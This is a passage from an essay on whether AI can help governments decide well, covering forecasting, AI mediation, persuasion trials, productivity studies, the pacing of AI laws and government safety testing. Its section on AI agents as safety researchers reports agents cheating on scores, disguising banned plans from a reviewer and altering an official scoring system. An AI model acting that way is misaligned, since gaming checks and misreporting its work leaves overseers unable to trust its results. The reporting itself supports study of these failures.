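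Some ForecastBench questions come with a current prediction market price, which is already a good forecast. In a pseudonymous forum post, *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that none of the 527 entrants had clearly beaten that price by August 2026, after allowing for how many might do so by luck. If that is right, the top AI systems and the superforecasters perform similarly on these questions partly because neither improves much on the market price.

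AI may only need to match good forecasters to help people notice dangers early. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A small agency could therefore keep up-to-date AI forecasts on hundreds of AI risks that no market covers, although it would have to check whether the forecasts were as good on these questions as on those that markets cover.

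### From forecasts to policies

An official choosing a policy needs to know what will happen if the government adopts it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The systems have since improved, but experts at the institute still thought they were worse than the best human forecasters at answering these questions.

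Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be high or low, and that governments adopt a strict rule in 80% of high-danger cases and 20% of low-danger ones. The rule halves the chance of a serious accident, from 40% to 20% if the danger is high and from 4% to 2% if it is low.

The rule halves the risk in both cases. But governments that adopt it are mostly facing high danger, so the correct forecast of an accident is about 16% if they adopt the rule (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2%) and about 11% if they don't (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4%). An official comparing these forecasts would think that the rule caused accidents. To avoid this mistake, the official has to estimate what the rule would change if the underlying danger stayed the same. Nobody can check that estimate by waiting, because only one of the two policies will happen.

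### A machine that looks for common ground

People who agree about the facts can still disagree about what to do. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator for such disagreements and named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It used a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The team published its experiments in 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

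Each participant in a small group wrote a private opinion on a British political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election used those predictions to pick a winner. The participants criticised the winning statement, and the AI system revised it.

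The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The team found similar results in an online citizens' assembly of about 200 people recruited to resemble the British population.

The 56% is a modest lead over mediators who were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can outperform a professional mediator. The machine also didn't check facts, and participants never spoke to one another. Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, pointed out that without talking, they had no chance to explain their feelings and develop empathy. She also worried about minorities too small to influence a group's statement but badly affected by the result.

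This kind of mediation could help rivals in an assurance game, where much of the difficulty is finding wording that everyone accepts, but in a prisoner's dilemma the parties might sign the AI's statement and then break it.

The participants also had little reason to misstate their views. Suppose two governments are negotiating a limit on training runs, and one wants 100 units of computing while the other wants 200. A mediator that proposes the midpoint will suggest 150. If the second government claims to want 300, the midpoint becomes 200, which is what it actually wanted. A mediator for real negotiations would need some defence against this, which the British experiments didn't have to test.

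### Persuasion with true and false claims

An AI that can explain a policy clearly can also argue for a bad one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat unrelated to politics.

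| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The AI models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The debaters had chosen the policies, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. There was no convincing evidence that any of the human persuaders was better than the average AI.

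The AI's main advantage was speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The normal AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each kind of persuader was.

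The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which AI also persuaded people mainly through facts and evidence, while tailoring messages to each person had mixed results.

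A public health agency could use the same abilities to answer thousands of people's questions about a vaccine, and someone else could use them to spread false claims about it. People may feel they have learned as much from one system as from the other, so the safeguard has to come mostly from whoever builds and runs the AI, or from independent fact-checkers, rather than from the audience's judgement.

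When the researchers questioned participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 15 pence more than those who chatted with professional fundraisers, but the researchers found no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

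The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who each chatted with a stranger, usually for 10 to 15 minutes. A minister who hears from an AI lobbyist will probably also hear from its opponents and from colleagues she has known for years. But a minister who relies on one AI adviser every day would have far more exposure than the participants did, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations make the effects last.

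### AI agents as safety researchers

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 tested whether AI can do research on its own, and their results seem to conflict. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference probably comes mostly from the tasks.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small AI models, such as deception and flattering agreement with the user. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed a way to retrain the model, spent about 30 minutes training it, and saw its scores on several safety tests before trying again. They also read one another's results.

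The score measured what share of the gap to perfect behaviour the training closed. If a model behaved well 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the training had closed half the gap. The agents had to improve results on every test to get a good overall score, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The leading method for each fault also improved results on another test that the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

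For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the human researchers couldn't see their scores and try again. The agents also tried about 150 methods per fault, while the humans proposed about four. Even if scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, compared with about one for the best of four.

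Chen and colleagues conclude more modestly that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. Starting an agent with a human idea also made little difference. In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours. The retrained model scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Two of the authors work at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that such methods work.

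A second AI system looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the agents that cheated resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, but some tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. The true number could be higher, since the second system may have missed some cheating.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents a less structured task. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent with six days, $3,000 of AI use and extra computing. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. They gave them 2 and 1 on a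 scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They debugged their computers, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests and never started again. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. One agent failed to build the detector, so it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both agents stopped with more than half their AI budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol had mostly the same problems in a repeat of that project, though it used up its budget in just over two days.

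Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. The core team included Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued that AI is a normal technology, and it stated that some of its members doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help. However, the team also reported that the agents didn't get stuck in errors, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering had predicted they would.

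Agents can try hundreds of solutions when they have a reliable score, but they are much worse at deciding what to measure or when an idea has failed. These judgements matter a great deal for AI safety because nobody has a test for a fault that nobody has noticed, and without a test the agents in the first experiment had nothing to improve. AI may therefore speed up fixing known errors before it helps people notice new dangers.

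Some of these weaknesses may not last. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 matched or surpassed human baselines at tasks in building AI systems, though these tasks also had scores. The model took measurements before designing anything, started a main training run within 44 minutes and planned its work around the deadline, which Opus 4.8 had done badly in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues.

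The newest models don't always show such discipline. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) finds that agents carry out plans better than they choose them. In one run, Claude Fable 5 spent about 72% of its time investigating how fast its training ran. In some other runs, agents altered the official scoring system.

Skill at training AI models also speeds up the development of more powerful ones. Chen and colleagues worry that capability research will speed up more than safety research, because developers can often tell quickly whether a model has become more capable, while some safety faults may appear only after days of work. If AI made safety research three times faster and capability research five times faster, safety research would fall further behind capability research, even though there would be more of it than before.

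### Decisions without an answer key

In most of these experiments, researchers could check who was right, because a hotel review was either fake or genuine and a forecast either came true or didn't. Suppose instead that a government is deciding whether companies may release the weights of a powerful model. Some people want to prevent misuse, some want cheaper software, and some fear that a few companies will gain too much power. An AI adviser could improve everyone's estimate of each effect, but better estimates wouldn't settle how much each effect should count against the others.

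Opponents also adapt. People who write fake hotel reviews for a living will change their methods once somebody has a new way of detecting fakes, even though the reviews they have already written stay the same. If officials used AI to summarise comments on a proposed rule, companies would learn which wording made it into the summary. An experiment that gives AI to only one side can't measure this adaptation, so its results may be too optimistic.

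Political decisions also take much longer than most experiments. A person who follows bad advice on one of six forecasting questions can do better on the next, whereas a ministry may choose a licensing system once in ten years. In that time, the staff will change, the AI model will change several times, and the people who asked for the advice may leave before anyone knows whether it was good.

Researchers could make the experiments more realistic. They could ask 40 teams of officials to draft a rule for a fictional AI product, and let half the teams use AI. Lobbyists with their own AI would try to weaken every draft. Experts who didn't know which teams had used AI could then look for loopholes, and a panel of citizens could judge whether each rule served their interests. The teams would meet again some months later to respond to an unexpected accident. The experiment would still lack real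 power and real money, but it would test all four tasks of wise management together, under some of the pressure that officials face.

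## What happens when organisations and governments use AI

Organisations have real power and money, which experiments lack, and their employees have to check, combine and use one another's work. An AI system can therefore help every employee without helping the organisation much, if someone who has to deal with the extra output doesn't have time. Software companies provide the best evidence because they adopted AI early and keep dated records of almost everything their programmers do.

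AI helps individual programmers at work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combines three trials in which companies gave randomly chosen developers an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the true gain could be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

### A company that doubled its output

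In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He would judge them by pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

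The average developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% of that increase came when a developer first used AI, and the rest came with continued use.

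Developers chose when to start, so the keenest might have improved anyway. Two stricter methods gave a gain of only 14% to 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

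The company had trouble reviewing all this code. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests had tripled, so reviewers commented on about two-thirds more of them than before, but the number with no human comment roughly quadrupled. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes, so there was no sudden drop in quality. That doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

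This company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limit on spending on AI tools. Its bill for one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but in older projects the gain was 12% and may have been due to chance. Many governments run much older software than this company, so they should probably expect smaller gains.

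Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappears after adjusting for differences between contributors. The review rate was lowest for "fleet operators", who run many AI agents at once. Colleagues reviewed about half of their pull requests in early 2024, but less than 30% later.

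### From code to products that people use

A company benefits from a pull request only once the code becomes part of something people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

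People may adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool look effective. The researchers therefore made the same comparison for a paid GitHub subscription without AI features, and its apparent effect soon faded away. The effects of AI lasted for at least 30 weeks, but they shrank at each stage between writing code and publishing a product:

| Stage | Output after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of output before |
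|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

AI tends to write longer code than necessary, which inflates the first figure. The last figure is also uncertain because it excludes most of the developers, who had published no releases before adopting AI.

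Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. If the earlier stage produces x times as much and human effort stays the same, the values they fitted imply that the next stage produces (0.75x^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3) times as much. Early tools that only completed lines of code multiplied the amount of code by 3.3. The formula predicts that developers would then change 1.55 times as many files, and they changed 1.51 times as many.

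However much the supply of code grows, the next stage can grow by at most 59%, and releases, the last stage, by only about 9%. Newer AI agents have done better than that because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The bottleneck can therefore move as AI improves. Similarly, speeding up negotiation over a rule would save time that faster analysis of it could not.

The researchers also examined four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The new apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. In its September 2026 account of the research, MIT Sloan adds that user reviews did not increase to match.

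The two studies suggest different reasons why gains grow over time. He et al. found that output rose as each developer used AI more, but could not separate the effect of practice from that of improvements in the models. Demirer et al. found that gains among the first users of Claude Code rose sharply after a better model came out, and think this explains more of the increase than practice does. An organisation that wants larger gains would invest in training if practice matters most, but could wait for better models if they matter more.

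### How fast Anthropic's research is going

Anthropic uses AI to build AI, so its research could speed up more than most other organisations' research. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

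Yet the research had sped up less than one might expect from these figures. In its July safety report for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". It also found that AI had not sped up development enough to cross the company's threshold of roughly a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

Both findings can be true, because a share of the work is not a measure of speed. Suppose AI makes 26% of the work ten times faster, makes another 64% one and a half times faster and doesn't affect the remaining 10%. Work that used to take 100 days would take about 55, so the speed would less than double. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic too. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, however quickly AI writes the code.

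Outsiders can't easily check either finding. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff did them, and had a separate Claude model rate how much AI had contributed. If that model overrated AI's contribution, the index would be too high.

The evidence on acceleration has also been weak. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its judgement about AI research. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. Public tests can't settle the matter. As Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, only evidence from inside AI companies can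 show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

Anthropic's figures also show that people look at very little of the AI's work. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any time in August. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and passed about 50 of them to people. Fifty may be enough if the automated checks reliably find the worst cases, but people would have to read a random sample of the rest to find out.

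### What civil servants gained

Governments have mostly evaluated AI assistants by asking staff how much time they save. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, which helps with emails, documents and meetings. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Work and Pensions ran a better trial that compared users with staff who did not have the tool, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day.

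Both results rely on people's own estimates of their time, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers did a randomly chosen set of tasks with AI and the rest without it. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Tools newer than the early-2025 ones in the trial may well save time, but people may be no better at judging how much.

In its trial of the same Microsoft assistant, Britain's Department for Business and Trade looked for effects beyond time saved. Most users were satisfied, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive. When they watched a small number of people do set tasks, those with the assistant summarised reports faster and better than those without it, but analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately.

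Stray and colleagues supplemented self-reports by comparing the code that 25 users and 14 non-users of an AI coding tool produced over two years at Norway's labour and welfare agency. The users were more active than the non-users even before they got the tool, and their activity did not change significantly afterwards. Without the earlier records, this difference would have looked like an effect of the tool. With so few people, though, the study could have missed a modest gain.

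### Consultations and public deliberation

AI can also help governments understand what large numbers of people tell them. A British government team built a tool called Consult, which sorts written responses to public consultations into themes. The Scottish Government first used it in 2025, on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials checked the tool's results against their own analysis and found them nearly identical.

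This is good evidence that AI can count common opinions cheaply. But a single unusual response can matter more than a thousand that agree. Suppose five of 2,000 responses point out a loophole that would make a rule useless. A tool could miss all five and still sort 99.75% of the responses correctly. Officials who read every response have some chance of noticing the loophole, so if they stop, they need a separate search for unusual points.

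Public deliberation is more demanding than consultation because people have to consider one another's views. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) reports on five workshops held to learn what makes deliberation difficult, with 35 people from charities, advocacy groups and other civic organisations. Participants struggled to include marginalised people, reach a shared understanding, show how a discussion had led to its result, and connect the discussion with other tools and institutions.

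The researchers then designed two systems to help. BCause turns a meeting transcript into a map of the arguments, so that people who weren't there can continue the discussion online. DemocraticReflection collects an audience's reactions during a live event and uses AI to help put them to the speakers. The workshops are useful evidence of what organisers want, but the people who attended would not decide whether to act on the results.

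Taiwan has connected online deliberation to government more closely than most countries. In 2015 it used a website called Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. Polis users vote on one another's short statements but can't reply to them, and software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support across the groups. The following year, the government adopted rules that drew on the points of agreement. In 2024 about 450 randomly selected citizens discussed fraudulent online advertisements in small groups with an automated moderator. A law passed that July made platforms responsible for checking their advertisers' identities.

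The government helped by asking about a problem it intended to act on. Ministers might have passed a similar law anyway, so it is hard to know how much the deliberation changed. The discussions may also have helped by showing legislators that the public supported a measure that large platforms disliked. A country that copied Taiwan's software would probably get much less from it if its own officials were unwilling to respond to the public.

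Changing how a group decides can also help, without AI. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, cite the Swiss city of Aarau, which adopted a fairer voting method. The method produced more winners, represented more voters and spread the results more evenly across the city. Aarau is small, but it is an exception to MacAskill's observation that institutions rarely use research on voting.

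### Skills that people stop using

In the experiment with Turkish students, an ordinary chatbot interfered with learning. AI may also cause experienced professionals to lose skills they already have. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The AI highlights possible growths on the screen as a doctor examines the bowel. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and after the AI was introduced they used it for some patients but not others.

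In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. If a decline in the doctors' skill caused the whole difference, they would have missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

Other causes are possible, because nobody assigned the patients at random. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before AI was introduced. AI is unlikely to have made them worse while they were using it, which suggests that the patients or the workload had changed too. The study is a good reason to test for loss of skill, but it doesn't show how much skill the doctors lost.

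In a randomised trial published in 2026, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those who used AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who didn't use it. People who asked the AI to explain things tended to learn more than people who let it write the code.

Organisations that let skills decline may also get less from AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions, in which people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. A company that saves money by hiring fewer beginners could therefore run short of people able to direct its AI, though perhaps not for several years.

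### How to find out whether decisions improve

Most of these studies measured time, satisfaction or the amount of work people produced. AI-amplified intelligence can help people manage AI only if it leads to better decisions, and evaluators could test more directly whether it does.

| What evaluators usually measure | What governing well requires | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes that staff say they save | Staff use the time for something valuable | Give the tool to randomly chosen offices first, then compare backlogs and errors |
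| Agreement between AI and officials on common themes | Officials notice the objections that matter | Add a few realistic responses that describe a real loophole, and count how many reach the officials |
| Number of documents reviewed | Reviewers find serious mistakes | Plant known mistakes and record how many each reviewer finds |
| Participants' satisfaction with a discussion | The discussion changes the decision for the better | Ask officials to write down their preferred policy beforehand, and have independent experts compare it with the final one |
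| Accuracy with AI | Staff can manage when AI fails | Have staff handle some cases without it |

Governments could start by testing AI on decisions they make often. Suppose tribunals overturn 10% of a ministry's decisions about disability benefits, and AI would reduce that to 9%. If the ministry randomly assigned cases to officials with and without AI, it would need about 13,500 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A large ministry makes that many quite quickly. The ministry would also have to check that claimants in both groups were equally likely to appeal, since a decision that nobody challenges can still be wrong.

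A government makes far fewer decisions about how to regulate powerful AI, and no tribunal will rule on which ones were right. It could still ask officials to record what they expect each rule to do, such as a 70% chance that companies will report at least 20 serious incidents in the first year. Scoring enough of these predictions would show whether officials with AI predict the effects of their rules better than officials without it. It would also give ministers an early reason to change a rule that isn't working as expected.

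## Measuring the speed of governance against the speed of AI

Officials can only fix a failing rule in time if AI doesn't change too much while they work on it. Researchers can roughly measure how long a law takes to come into force and how much AI's abilities grow in the meantime, but people who say governance is too slow usually give examples instead.

### Where the pacing problem comes from

The idea that law falls behind technology is much older than today's AI. In his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*, Larry Downes wrote that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". According to the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018), Downes mostly welcomed the gap, while most scholars of technology policy see it as a problem.

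Marchant, whom Metzinger quoted in Brussels, made a stronger claim in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*. He argued that technology is speeding up while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures are often gridlocked, regulations become hard to change and courts take years. His *Addressing the Pacing Problem*, in the same 2011 book, discusses remedies.

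Technology Liberation Front gives three reasons why governance falls behind technology: inventors combine existing technologies into new ones, people quickly get used to each tool and want a better one, and governments have become more dysfunctional. Only the last concerns government itself, so a legislature could work as fast as it ever did and still fall behind. The blog doesn't conclude that governments are helpless, and cites the economist Tyler Cowen's observation that modern transport and communications helped them grow in the twentieth century.

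### How fast the time horizon doubles

In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated that time horizons at a 50% success rate had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Most later estimates of the doubling time are around four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

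The choice between these rates matters a great deal. If a law takes L months and the time horizon doubles every d months, there will be L/d doublings before the law takes effect. For a law that takes two years:

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---:|---:|
| 196.5 days (trend since 2019) | 3.7 | 13-fold |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 5.6 | 48-fold |
| 4 months (later estimates) | 6 | 64-fold |
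| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 8.2 | 300-fold |

Recent estimates are also the least reliable. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The change in tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

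Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warns against taking that number literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, the top of that range is more than a year ahead of the bottom. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

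### Sixty-three months of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most comprehensive AI law in force, and its dates are well documented. The last column of this table is calculated on the assumption that the time horizon doubled every seven months, roughly the trend since 2019.

| Step | Date | Months since proposal | Doublings |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| European Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 0 | 0 |
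| Parliament and member states agree on its content | December 2023 | 32 | 4.6 |
| The law enters into force | August 2024 | 39 | 5.6 |
| Bans on a few uses apply | February 2025 | 45 | 6.4 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 | 7.3 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 | 9 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply | December 2027 | 79 | 11.3 |
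| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | August 2028 | 87 | 12.4 |

Nine doublings are a 512-fold increase. Even this is probably too low, because METR's estimates imply about eight doublings in just over three years, between GPT-4 and the early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, a law that took only two years would leave time for six doublings, a 64-fold increase. Legislators would have to finish in a year to keep the increase to eightfold.

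The AI Act might have been worse if it had passed faster. If legislators had finished within a year of the proposal, the law would have passed before ChatGPT was released and would probably have neglected general-purpose models, as the first draft did. The slow negotiations gave legislators time to notice the omission.

The later delays are harder to defend. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for high-risk AI inside products by a year. It did so partly because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. At a four-month doubling time, the 16-month delay adds four doublings.

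### Longer tasks and greater danger

A 64-fold increase in the time horizon doesn't make AI 64 times as dangerous, because a long task can be harmless and a short one disastrous. Reconciling a company's old accounts might take an accountant weeks, but deleting them takes seconds.

A 50% success rate is also too low for a hospital to rely on, but it can be enough for an attacker, who can often try again. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated cyberattack in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). At a 30% success rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody noticed the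 failures.

The institute separately tracks performance on cyber tasks, a more direct measure of one danger. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. By May 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and two new models were ahead of even that trend. The tests limited how much text a model could process, so they may understate what an attacker with more money could do.

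Evidence from ordinary work suggests slower progress. METR's November update added more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, and that records from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in practice. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. A few months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but they are a good reason not to treat METR's numbers as a forecast of AI's effect on the economy.

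A government should therefore use different growth rates for different rules. It could review rules about hacking tools each time the institute's cyber results double, and rules about hiring when surveys show that many more employers use AI.

### Faster laws in California and New York

American states have legislated faster than the EU. California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, enough time for about three doublings at four months each. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers.

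Two narrower California laws took effect the same day. One requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and the other requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

Legislators introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027, 22 months or five and a half doublings later. Its requirements are similar to those of SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

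The one-year figure for California leaves out an earlier attempt. In 2024 its legislators passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California took almost two years if the count starts when that bill was introduced.

Disclosure laws are also easier to write than laws that require specific precautions. Legislators don't have to predict what AI will be able to do, because developers must describe their own precautions and update them. But a developer with weak precautions may be able to comply by describing them honestly.

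### What government testers can see

Someone also has to check whether companies' disclosures are true. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart will receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth as much, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but many of them do other work, such as encouraging businesses to use AI.

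The British institute's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. But The Star reports that companies don't tell the testers how their top models are trained. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute also has no legal power to demand models, so it depends on companies to volunteer them.

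ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic left the UK's safety testing institute out of voluntary pre-release testing for the first time. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier. The Russian-language Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that some British officials suspected the American government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but nobody confirmed this and Anthropic declined to comment.

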